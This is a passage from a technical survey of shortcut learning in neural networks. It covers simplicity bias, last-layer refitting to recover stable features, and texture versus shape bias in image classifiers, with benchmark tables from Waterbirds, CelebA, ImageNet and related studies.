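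Puli and colleagues suggested almost the opposite, that high learning rates keep margins, and so the two groups' losses, more alike. Barsbey and colleagues tested this on two datasets and found the losses more alike at low learning rates. The difference was small on Coloured MNIST, so their objection rests mainly on the other dataset, which pairs a bright digit with a dim one. In their own experiments, test accuracy rose with the peak share of the loss that came from the exceptions during training. That fits their explanation, but a correlation across runs does not prove the cause.

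### Finding shortcuts early in training

If a network learns the shortcut first, its early predictions should reveal which examples lack it. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, proved this for a two-layer network. In the first steps, the shortcut's contribution to the score grows faster than the stable feature's by the ratio

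$$\frac{(n_{\text{same}} - n_{\text{other}})\,\|v_s\|^2}{n_{\text{class}}\,\|v_c\|^2}.$$

Here $n_{\text{same}}$ and $n_{\text{other}}$ count the examples with this shortcut in its usual class and in the other class, $n_{\text{class}}$ is the size of the usual class, and $\|v_s\|$ and $\|v_c\|$ are the sizes of the shortcut and the stable feature in the input. For the cows and camels, the counts give a ratio of 0.9, as in the earlier calculation of statistical skew. If the grass signal is twice as large as the shape signal, the ratio rises to 3.6. The formula combines predictivity, measured by the counts, with availability, measured by the sizes.

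SPARE trains a network for an epoch or two (an epoch is one pass through the data) and groups the examples in each class by the network's output. It then continues training, sampling the smaller groups more often. This raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 91.6% on Waterbirds, and from 28.4% to 76.9% on UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts. Both results relied on group labels in the validation data to choose when to group the examples.

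They also used SPARE without such labels on nine broad classes of ImageNet photographs. From the groups formed in a few early epochs, they found that the network associated green leaves with insects and mistook many frogs for insects. Early detection can still miss a shortcut that the network learns later. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports a Waterbirds test in which a measure of availability failed to detect a shortcut that the network learned more slowly than the true label.

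### Transformers and the benefits of simplicity

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also have a strong simplicity bias. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) compares them with LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences, on rules that map strings of bits to a yes-or-no answer. Transformers tend to learn rules whose answer rarely changes when one bit flips. This makes them robust to noisy inputs after training on clean ones, but if they train on noisy inputs, they can fail to learn the rule that is correct for clean ones. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) continues this work by comparing transformers with simpler networks under the same conditions.

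Language models also learn simple statistics early. *Position* cites a 2025 study by Chang and Bergen, which found that they soon develop a small subnetwork that predicts the next word from the current one alone. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that large pretrained models tend to use shortcuts on simple reasoning tasks. Those models are several generations old, and the 2026 experiments on bit strings use tasks far simpler than those of current language models. The experiments show that the architecture does not remove the bias, but they do not measure how much of it remains after training at the largest scale.

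The bias often helps when the training and test distributions are the same. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that gradient starvation prevents overfitting, because a network that already predicts well from its strongest features learns little from weak ones that may be noise. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) similarly states that the simplicity bias of larger networks helps prevent overfitting.

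Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe when simplicity helps under shift. They treat learning as compression, in which the best rule minimises the bits needed to describe the rule plus the bits needed to describe the labels given the rule. Suppose a background rule takes 10 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, while a shape rule takes 500 bits and is always right. Correcting the background rule's mistakes takes about 0.29 bits per image, so with more than about 1,700 images the shape rule gives the shorter total description, and the learner moves away from the background shortcut.

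More data can also have the opposite effect. Suppose a stable rule takes 500 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while a complicated rule based on the peculiarities of one hospital takes 5,000 bits and is right 99% of the time. Above about 11,600 images, the hospital rule gives the shorter total description, counting both the rule and the corrections for its errors, so a smaller training set would protect the learner from it. Marty and colleagues found that networks learned solutions in the same order as ideal compressors on a partly synthetic benchmark. The results of Shah and colleagues are harder to reconcile with this account. Their networks kept using the noisy linear coordinate although they had enough data to learn the slabs, which predicted the label perfectly and which an ideal compressor would probably have preferred.

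## Whether stable features are missing from the representation or ignored by the last layer

When Shah and colleagues scrambled the simple coordinate, their networks did no better than guessing, so the predictions did not depend on the harder coordinates. But the representation could still have contained them. A stable feature has no effect on the score if it is missing from the representation or if the last layer gives it a weight of zero. Fitting a new linear classifier is enough to use an ignored feature, but a missing one requires retraining the network.

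### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a procedure that tests for the second case and also repairs it:

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the ordinary training set, shortcut included.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others.
3. Compute the representation of each example in a small set where all groups are equally large, and fit a new last layer to these vectors by logistic regression.

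In the balanced set, the shortcut alone gives no information about the label, so the new last layer has little to gain from it. If the representation lacks the stable features, no last layer can do well on every group. The 2022 results, for a ResNet-50 on images and the language model BERT on text, were:

| | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, refitted | Average, ERM | Average, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
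| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and a model can use words like "never" as a shortcut for predicting "contradicts". Average accuracy falls because it weights the groups by their share of the training set, where the shortcut helps.

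Refitting needs group labels only for the balanced set. Group DRO, which trains by minimising the loss on the worst group, needs them for the whole training set. It scored 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

The balanced set for Waterbirds had about 500 images, far fewer than the 2,048 features in the representation. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore used a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and averaged ten fits on different balanced subsets. Without the penalty, the Waterbirds score was 87.7%.

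Refitting also works better on examples the network has not seen. When the team refitted on a balanced subset of the training data, worst-group accuracy was only 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on CivilComments. The network had probably partly memorised the rare examples, so the new last layer could no longer learn from them where the shortcut fails. In another run, the team kept the rare groups out of ERM training and used them only for refitting. The CelebA network, which saw no blond men during ERM, had a worst-group accuracy of 21.7% before refitting and 89.0% after.

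### Group balance and the scale of features

LaBonte and colleagues (2023) reported that refitting the last layer helps even when the held-out set is as unbalanced as the training set. If so, something about refitting itself would counteract the shortcut. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that the representations of training examples collapse onto class averages dominated by the large groups, and that refitting on fresh examples then produces a less biased max-margin classifier. They found no such collapse within the usual length of training, and the refitted layer was still far from the max-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps.

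They then varied the size of the rare groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the common ones, separately in the training and held-out sets. Refitting gave significant gains over ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. They attribute the 2023 result mainly to such differences in balance, some of which came from balancing the classes. On MultiNLI, where the classes are already balanced, ERM beat every form of refitting that did not use group labels.

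A last layer refitted at a given balance also scored about the same as a whole network trained by ERM at that balance. This is good evidence that the representation was not the main problem on these datasets, because the network trained on balanced data could have learned better features, yet it scored little better. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also refits the last layer on frozen ERM features, which it describes as the state of the art for group robustness, and uses this to calculate exactly how each example's weight affects the fitted layer.

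A last layer can also improve without balanced data. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) point out that a small-norm classifier favours features with a large variance, such as a magnified shortcut. Whitening removes this advantage by making the dimensions of the representation uncorrelated, each with variance 1. The squared norm of a classifier then equals its mean squared margin on the training data, so the max-margin classifier avoids margins larger than necessary. The equal-margin condition of Puli and colleagues has a similar effect.

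On Waterbirds, whitening the frozen features of a trained ResNet-50 raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points without using group labels. Whitening did not change the information in the representation, so the gain came from how the last layer used it. Whitening also helped on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature in that dataset and may be needed for the task. Their main experiments, like the earlier ones, use ResNet-50 and BERT, which are very small by 2026 standards.

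### Specialised training, architecture and pretraining

If the last layer is the problem, methods designed to avoid shortcuts may succeed by improving that layer and not the features. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by refitting the last layer after different kinds of training. On Waterbirds, refitting raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90%. Across six image and text datasets, no specialised method beat ERM by more than one or two points after refitting. Refitting did not improve the best group DRO networks, apparently because their last layers were already close to optimal. The exception was on satellite images, where refitting helped these networks adapt to later years.

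Regularisation showed a similar pattern on CelebA. Training without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting, about 5 points below the best setting, but the highest after it. Data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, could damage the features. Blending pairs of satellite images lowered the score after refitting from 42% to 30%. Erasing random blocks of the image worsened results on Waterbirds, perhaps because a block is more likely to cover the whole bird than the whole background.

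The choice of network mattered more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks each on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 each on satellite images and chest X-rays. On every dataset except the X-rays, networks with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after refitting, in a nearly linear relationship. Convolutional networks and transformers did not differ consistently. A large convolutional network called ConvNeXt did best, with worst-group accuracy of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA.

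Most of these networks had been through pretraining, which here means training on ImageNet before training on the dataset of interest. A high refitted score may therefore owe more to ImageNet than to the ERM run under study. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the two contributions for a ResNet-50:

| Training before refitting | Waterbirds, worst group after refitting | CelebA, worst group after refitting |
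|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then ERM on the dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| ERM on the dataset only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, nearly all the useful features came from ImageNet pretraining. With ERM without pretraining, the refitted last layer did little better than guessing on its worst group. The dataset's size could explain this without the shortcut, since 4,795 images may be too few to learn to recognise birds from scratch, whatever the background. On CelebA, which is much larger, ERM without pretraining learned most of the needed features despite the shortcut, so CelebA is much better evidence that ERM learns stable features.

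The tie between ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds is weak evidence that the two learn equally good features, because both started from a network that already had them. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a main measure of feature learning. A ConvNeXt pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, whose classes include many of the same bird species, scored 94% before any training on Waterbirds and 94.3% after.

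### Refitting across several domains

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, reached a similar conclusion about a different kind of shift. In domain generalisation, the training data come from several known sources, or domains, such as photographs and paintings of the same kinds of object, and the test data come from a domain absent from training, such as sketches. They trained a ResNet-50 by ERM on the training domains, froze it, and fitted a new last layer using labelled examples from all domains, including the test domain. They call this cheating, because a real learner would not have those examples. (They measured accuracy on other examples from the test domain.)

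The new last layer raised accuracy by about 10 to 15 percentage points over the best existing methods. It usually did about as well as a whole network trained on all the domains, though it was about 5 points behind on a few of them. The same procedure did not work reliably on a network that had only been pretrained, so the ERM training had contributed something here.

The experiment estimates the $\lambda$ term of the domain adaptation bound, which is the lowest combined training and test error that a single linear classifier can achieve on the frozen representation. A small $\lambda$ means that some last layer works for both distributions, but it does not identify that layer. Rosenfeld and colleagues also proposed a method that whitens each domain's features separately and uses no test-domain data. On Office-Home, a dataset of household and office objects in four styles, it beat an ordinary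 last layer by only about 3 points in each domain. Most of the 10 to 15 points therefore depended on labelled data from the test domain, which fits the impossibility theorems of Ben-David, Luu and colleagues.

### When the representation is the bottleneck

In *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) offer an account in which stable features can be either missing from the representation or ignored by the last layer. They analyse a small convolutional network whose inputs contain a stable feature and a shortcut. ERM learns both features if each agrees with the label more often than not, but the shortcut grows faster at every step if it agrees with the label more often than the stable feature does.

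Coloured MNIST, where the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time and the colour 85%, shows the size of the difference. In a linear model that starts from zero weights, the first updates are proportional to

$$0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5 \ \text{(digit)}, \qquad 0.85 - 0.15 = 0.7 \ \text{(colour)}.$$

The model therefore initially learns colour 1.4 times as fast as the stable feature. The final weights are proportional to the log-odds, which are 1.10 for the stable feature and 1.73 for colour, a ratio of about 1.6. The stable feature is weaker throughout training but still clearly present, and a last layer refitted on balanced data can recover it. If it correlates much less with the label, or if training is short, there may be very little to recover.

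This limits any later training that tries to select the stable features. Invariant risk minimisation looks for a representation on which the same last layer is best in every training environment. Its practical version, IRMv1, adds a penalty equal to the squared derivative of each environment's loss with respect to a common scaling of the network's outputs:

$$\sum_e \big(\mathbb{E}_e[\ell'(y f(x))\, y f(x)]\big)^2, \qquad \ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m}).$$

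The IRMv1 penalty is zero when all outputs are zero, because scaling zero changes nothing. Chen and colleagues prove that a strong penalty from the start keeps the network near this useless solution, so it learns neither feature. If ERM comes first and learns both features, the next IRMv1 step strengthens the stable one and weakens the shortcut. But if ERM has hardly learned the stable feature, the step weakens that too. These proofs cover simplified networks, but an experiment on Coloured MNIST supports them. IRMv1 reached 59.8% test accuracy on a frozen ERM representation, and 70.6% on one from a procedure that repeatedly trains on the examples the network still gets wrong while preserving what it has already learned. A classifier that recognised every digit correctly would score 75%, so the ERM representation accounted for much of the shortfall.

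Refitting gave mixed results on the less artificial datasets that Chen and colleagues tried:

| Task | ERM | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue images from a new hospital (average accuracy) | 74.3% | 95.1% |
| Toxic comments (worst-group accuracy) | 55.5% | 77.3% |
| Land use in satellite images (worst-region accuracy) | 33.6% | 42.0% |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs (macro F1, an average over species) | 28.2 | 23.2 |
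| Sentiment of product reviews (accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer) | 51.1% | 48.0% |

The refitting data for the tumours included images from the test distribution, which makes that gain easier to achieve. Refitting worsened performance in the last two rows, but the useful features may still have been present, because the original last layer is also a linear classifier on the same kind of representation and did better. A refitted score is only a lower bound on the best score a representation can support, and a poor choice of refitting data can make that bound loose.

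The chest X-ray results are harder to interpret. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the shortcut was the drain that doctors insert to treat it. Refitting the last layer rarely helped, which Izmailov and colleagues take as a sign that the original last layer already weighted the features well. If they are right, a better last layer cannot fix the remaining errors, which must come from the representation or from the images themselves.

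Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) report in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard key attributes towards the last layer. They also report that refitting a classifier on features from all layers significantly improves worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Feature contamination could cause a similar loss if a change of background switches off the neurons that encode the shape.

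### Decodable features and used features

A feature is decodable if a new classifier can recover it from the representation, even if the original network doesn't use it. With the representation $(s, b)$ and last-layer weights $(0, 1)$, shape $s$ is perfectly decodable but doesn't affect any prediction. To test whether a network uses a feature, one has to change that feature in the input and see whether the prediction changes.

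Kirichenko and colleagues did this on Waterbirds by replacing the backgrounds of test images with plain grey and keeping the ERM network's original last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks therefore used the bird, but a misleading background often outweighed it. The score for a whole image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much as in the formula $w_s s + w_b b$.

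Removing a feature from an image can give misleading evidence about what a network has learned. Kirichenko and colleagues also used two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a harder picture. If the digit is removed by making the top half black, the network may treat that half as a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0.

Being able to decode a feature also does not prove that ERM learned it. Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour and shape from networks with random weights, so the score of a refitted layer has to be compared with a baseline. For the two-part images, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the top digits alone, without the bottom images, and then refitted its last layer to classify the bottom images. This baseline was 92.5% for telling 7s from 9s, 92.1% for coats from dresses, and 61.4% for cars from trucks.

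When the top digit matched the label in every training image, the ERM networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Refitting the last layer raised it to about 99% for the 7s and 9s, well above the baseline, so the network had learned something about those digits that it did not need for its predictions. For the clothes and the vehicles, refitting did no better than the baseline. When 1% or 5% of the training images were exceptions, refitting beat the baseline on all three tasks. The exceptions led ERM to learn the harder feature, even when the network's own last layer still relied heavily on the shortcut.

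Even a score well above the baseline does not show what the network has learned. Rosenfeld and colleagues caution that a representation can be enough for good predictions without containing meaningful features. A new last layer might separate cows from camels by combining many fragments of texture and outline, none of which corresponds to the animal's shape. That combination could fail under a shift that the refitting data did not include.

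## Texture and shape in image classifiers

Researchers have closely studied two of the many kinds of feature that a network might use to classify a photograph: texture, such as fur or brickwork, and shape. Many once assumed that a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters across an image, combines edges into parts and parts into whole objects, and so recognises a cat by its shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture.

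### The cue-conflict experiment

The team first tested people and networks on 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. Both recognised nearly all of them, in colour and in greyscale. When the team reduced the objects to black silhouettes or edge drawings, the networks did much worse than people. But the networks had trained on photographs and had never processed a silhouette, so their poor results could be due to unfamiliar pictures just as easily as to a neglect of shape.

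The team designed cue-conflict images to avoid this problem by looking more like natural pictures. They used style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one picture with the textures of another, to combine the 160 object photographs with 48 texture pictures. The texture pictures showed patches of animal skin or, for many man-made objects, numerous copies of the object side by side. This produced 1,280 images, 80 for each category, including a cat with elephant skin. The team used only photographs and texture pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

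Ten people aged 20 to 29 each viewed all 1,280 images. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing. The participant then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The team gave instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture and told participants that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the team mapped ImageNet's 1,000 classes to the same 16 categories.

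Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match one of the two cues:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}.$$

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The measure excludes answers that match neither cue, and these were common. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

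### Small patches and Stylized-ImageNet

Image classifiers may rely on texture because it is usually enough to classify ImageNet images. Brendel and Bethge altered ResNet-50 so that each feature depends on only a small patch of the image. The resulting networks, called BagNets, cannot use the arrangement of distant parts. Even with patches of 9 by 9 pixels, their top-5 accuracy on ImageNet is 70.0%, meaning that the correct class is among the five highest-scoring ones for that share of images. According to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), BagNets also resemble several standard networks in their errors and in their sensitivity to different parts of the image.

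Geirhos and colleagues then built Stylized-ImageNet, a training set in which texture does not predict the label. They redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434, which replaced the photograph's texture with the painting's but mostly kept the large outlines. They used a different style-transfer algorithm from the one that made the cue-conflict images, so a network could not do well on the cue-conflict test merely by adapting to one algorithm's quirks.

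| Top-5 accuracy | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

The steep fall for small patches confirms that the stylised images contain little usable local texture. Training on these images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The architecture was the same, so CNNs are not inevitably biased towards texture.

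A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet scored only 16.4% on the stylised images, while one trained on stylised images scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that shape-based features generalise well. However, the second network had already been trained on ordinary ImageNet before it was trained on the stylised images, so some of the 82.6% may be left over from that earlier training.

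We would expect a classifier trained by ERM on Stylized-ImageNet to stop relying on texture, because texture does not predict the label in that dataset. In ordinary photographs both texture and shape predict the label, so the experiment does not explain why classifiers trained on them rely more on texture.

### Cropping, augmentation and architecture

Networks may favour texture because shape is harder to learn. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this by training networks on images with conflicting cues, labelled either by shape or by texture. Their cleanest dataset uses Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter (the texture) form a large letter (the shape), such as an H made of small Ts. Both letters can be identified without error. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letter at least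 as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data and fewer training epochs to learn the large letter.

This agrees with Hermann and Lampinen's results on synthetic images, where trained models relied more on shape than texture when both predicted the label perfectly. Shape is therefore not always less available than texture, and the texture bias must come largely from something about training on ImageNet.

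Part of the cause is random cropping, a standard training step that selects a random part of each photograph and enlarges it to full size. The crop can cover from 8% to 100% of the area, so about a quarter of crops show less than a third of the picture. A small crop of a dog may contain plenty of fur but no outline, and it is still labelled "dog". Cropping thus changes the training distribution so that texture predicts the label more reliably than shape does. When Hermann and colleagues always cropped the centre instead, shape bias rose in all four networks they tested. For ResNet-50, it rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

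They also altered the colours of the training images at random, blurred the images, and added noise. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above. Accuracy here is the share of images for which the top answer is correct.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet | Sketches of ImageNet classes | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% | 9.9% |
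| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% | 11.1% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% | 12.6% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the area | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| + alterations to 75% of images instead of 50% | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% | 15.1% |
| + three times as many epochs | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% | 14.9% |

Colour distortion and blur together raised shape bias by 11 points without lowering ImageNet accuracy. The remaining changes raised shape bias by another 31 points but lowered accuracy by almost 6 points.

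A network can have a higher shape bias without being better at recognising shapes. Hermann and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 to predict how far an image had been rotated, which requires no class labels, and then trained new final layers on ImageNet. The network's shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one trained with class labels throughout. But it classified almost the same share of conflict images by shape, 14.2% compared with 13.5%. Its shape bias was higher because it classified fewer of the images by texture, 29.8% compared with 48.2%.

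Changing the training objective affected shape bias less than changing the images. SimCLR, which learns similar representations for altered copies of the same photograph, had a shape bias of 37.0%. A network trained on class labels with the same alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations seem to account for SimCLR's advantage.

Replacing convolution with attention, the operation that transformers use to combine information across positions, also made little difference. The shape bias was 20.2% with attention and 23.2% without it. CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the primate visual system, scored 20.3%. Architecture can still matter, since AlexNet and VGG-16 were both trained on ImageNet but their shape biases differed by 26 points in the original experiment. Among 16 networks that Hermann and colleagues trained with the same settings, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to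 have a higher shape bias. This is the opposite of the trade-off in the table, so the relation between accuracy and shape bias depends on what one changes.

The texture-biased networks still contained information about shape. Hermann and colleagues froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on their features to identify the shape or the texture of the conflict images. Chance accuracy was 6.25%. Using AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifiers reached 77.9% accuracy for shape and 65.6% for texture. Using ResNet-50's last convolutional features, they reached 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Shape was harder to decode from later layers. In ResNet-50, these include a step that averages each feature over all positions, which discards where the feature occurred.

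The networks compute a good deal of shape information, but they lose some of it before the output and give too little weight to the rest. The texture bias therefore fits neither of the simple diagnoses from research on refitting the last layer. Some of the shape information may be present before training, as it was in Hermann and Lampinen's networks with random weights.

### Removing one cue at a time

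Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict design exaggerated the difference between networks and people. They raise three objections to the way it was carried out:

- The texture cue also contains colour and pieces of shape. A boat redrawn with a "chair" texture contains recognisable bits of chairs.
- Style transfer fills the background with the texture as well as the object. A CNN adds up evidence from all positions, so the texture gets more votes.
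- The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards answering by shape.

The objection about pieces of shape is partly a disagreement about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as any pattern whose statistics are the same across a region, so for them a field of small bottles is a texture. A network that recognises one of those bottles by its outline therefore scores as texture-biased. The objection about icons is plausible, but Burgert and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the icons, because their own experiment used written category names in a different task.

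That experiment removes one cue and measures how much accuracy remains. It uses 800 ImageNet photographs from the same 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. To disrupt global shape, the team cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid of tiles and shuffled them. To disrupt local shape, they used a 6 by 6 grid. To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale. Each of the 20 participants saw only one version of any photograph, so nobody could recognise a shuffled picture from having seen the original.

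The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. The two ResNet-50 networks have the same architecture, but one was trained with a basic recipe and the other with a modern recipe that uses longer training and more varied alterations of the training images.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
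| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was weakened, but only 28% when small image tiles were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape rather than texture, and that better training can greatly reduce this reliance.

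They also trained ResNet-50 on images from other domains. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture, which makes sense for classes such as fields and residential areas. The architecture was the same in every case, so these differences support Hermann and colleagues' emphasis on the data.

### Preference and reliance

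The two experiments measure different things, and a linear score makes the difference clear. Let $s$ and $t$ be $+1$ when the shape and the texture indicate "cat" and $-1$ when they indicate "elephant", and let the score be

$$f = 0.5\,s + t.$$

On a cat with elephant skin, the score is $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, so the classifier always follows the texture and has a shape bias of 0%. If a filter removes the texture and leaves $t = 0$, the score on a cat is $0.5$, so the classifier is still correct and keeps 100% of its accuracy. A ResNet-50 that keeps 80% of its accuracy without texture can therefore have a strong texture bias in Geirhos and colleagues' sense.

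People show the same gap between preference and reliance. They chose shape in 95.9% of their cue-matching answers, yet lost less than 4% of their accuracy when the 3-by-3 shuffle disrupted global shape. The large tiles probably contained enough other evidence. Burgert and colleagues themselves argue that a preferred cue need not be necessary. This distinction also counts against their title, because a suppression test cannot refute a claim about preference.

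Whether reliance or preference is the relevant measure depends on the shift. A sketch or a foggy photograph weakens texture without replacing it, so reliance on texture matters. When a shortcut reverses, as the background does for the cows and camels, one cue points to the wrong class, and the classifier's answer depends on its preference between the cues.

The suppression experiments did not suppress the cues equally. Burgert and colleagues found that the bilateral filter left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A larger loss of accuracy after the shuffle therefore does not prove that the network depends more on shape. The shape measurement also compares edges position by position, so it counts a contour as lost if its tile moves, even when the contour is intact inside the tile.

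Shuffled images are also shifted data. The cuts between tiles create long straight edges that do not occur in photographs, and these could mislead even a network that does not use the missing shape. The BagNet results give some reason to suspect this. In an image 224 pixels wide, each tile of a 6-by-6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, so about 60% of all 9-by-9 patches lie wholly inside a tile and survive the shuffle. The smallest BagNet uses only such patches and does fairly well on 1,000 classes, yet ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy on 16 categories after the shuffle. Either ResNet-50 needs larger structures, as Burgert and colleagues believe, or the cuts disturb it. Geirhos and colleagues cite earlier findings that CNNs still classify images well after an algorithm has turned them into pure texture, which destroys the global shape without adding a grid of cuts.

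Modern training raised the share of accuracy that ResNet-50 kept on the altered images from 28% to 62%. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such training can include alterations similar to those in the test, such as blanking out blocks of the image. The improvement may therefore come from exposure to broken-up images as well as from less reliance on local shape. Cue-conflict images also differ from the training data, and in Hermann and colleagues' test the standard ResNet-50 matched neither shape nor texture on about 40% of them.

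### Global shape in newer networks

In the largest comparison so far, published in *iScience* on 17 September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks of many architectures and training methods. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports that the researchers altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were black silhouettes. Others showed a texture, such as fur, without an outline. Still others filled the picture with many small copies of the object, which preserves its details but removes the single large outline.

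No network reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when recognition depended on the silhouette alone. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) mentions cats that were classified as "crossword puzzle", one of ImageNet's classes. This suggests that some networks respond to the stark black and white of a silhouette instead of its outline.

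The cause of the gap is less clear. In *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, Voss (2026) describes it as structural and not a matter of data or scale, but also reports that the researchers' leading explanation is training on large, passively collected datasets, and lists synthetic training images among the possible remedies. An explanation based on training data fits the earlier experiments better. If most of the models learned from similar photographs, one would also expect many architectures to share the weakness.

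In 2026, as in 2018, a network trained on photographs may contain the information needed to recognise a silhouette without connecting it to the right class. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) froze a standard ImageNet-trained CNN, fitted a new last layer to silhouettes from 70 classes, and obtained 92.9% accuracy on held-out silhouettes. The dataset has only 20 silhouettes per class, and they may resemble each other closely, so this is an easier task than recognising a silhouette after seeing only photographs. Still, the frozen features clearly carried a lot of information about outlines.

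Other recent results suggest that the gap has narrowed. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) tested five top-performing networks on cue-conflict images made from 3D models. When only the outer contour conveyed the shape, the networks classified by shape in 35% of trials and by texture in 27%. Their shape bias was therefore about 56%, far above the 22% of the 2018 ResNet-50, though the two tests used different images. People who were told to answer by shape were correct 87% of the time. The networks had no such instruction, but even if all their texture answers had been shape answers, they would have been correct in only about 61% of trials, so the difference in instructions cannot explain the whole gap.

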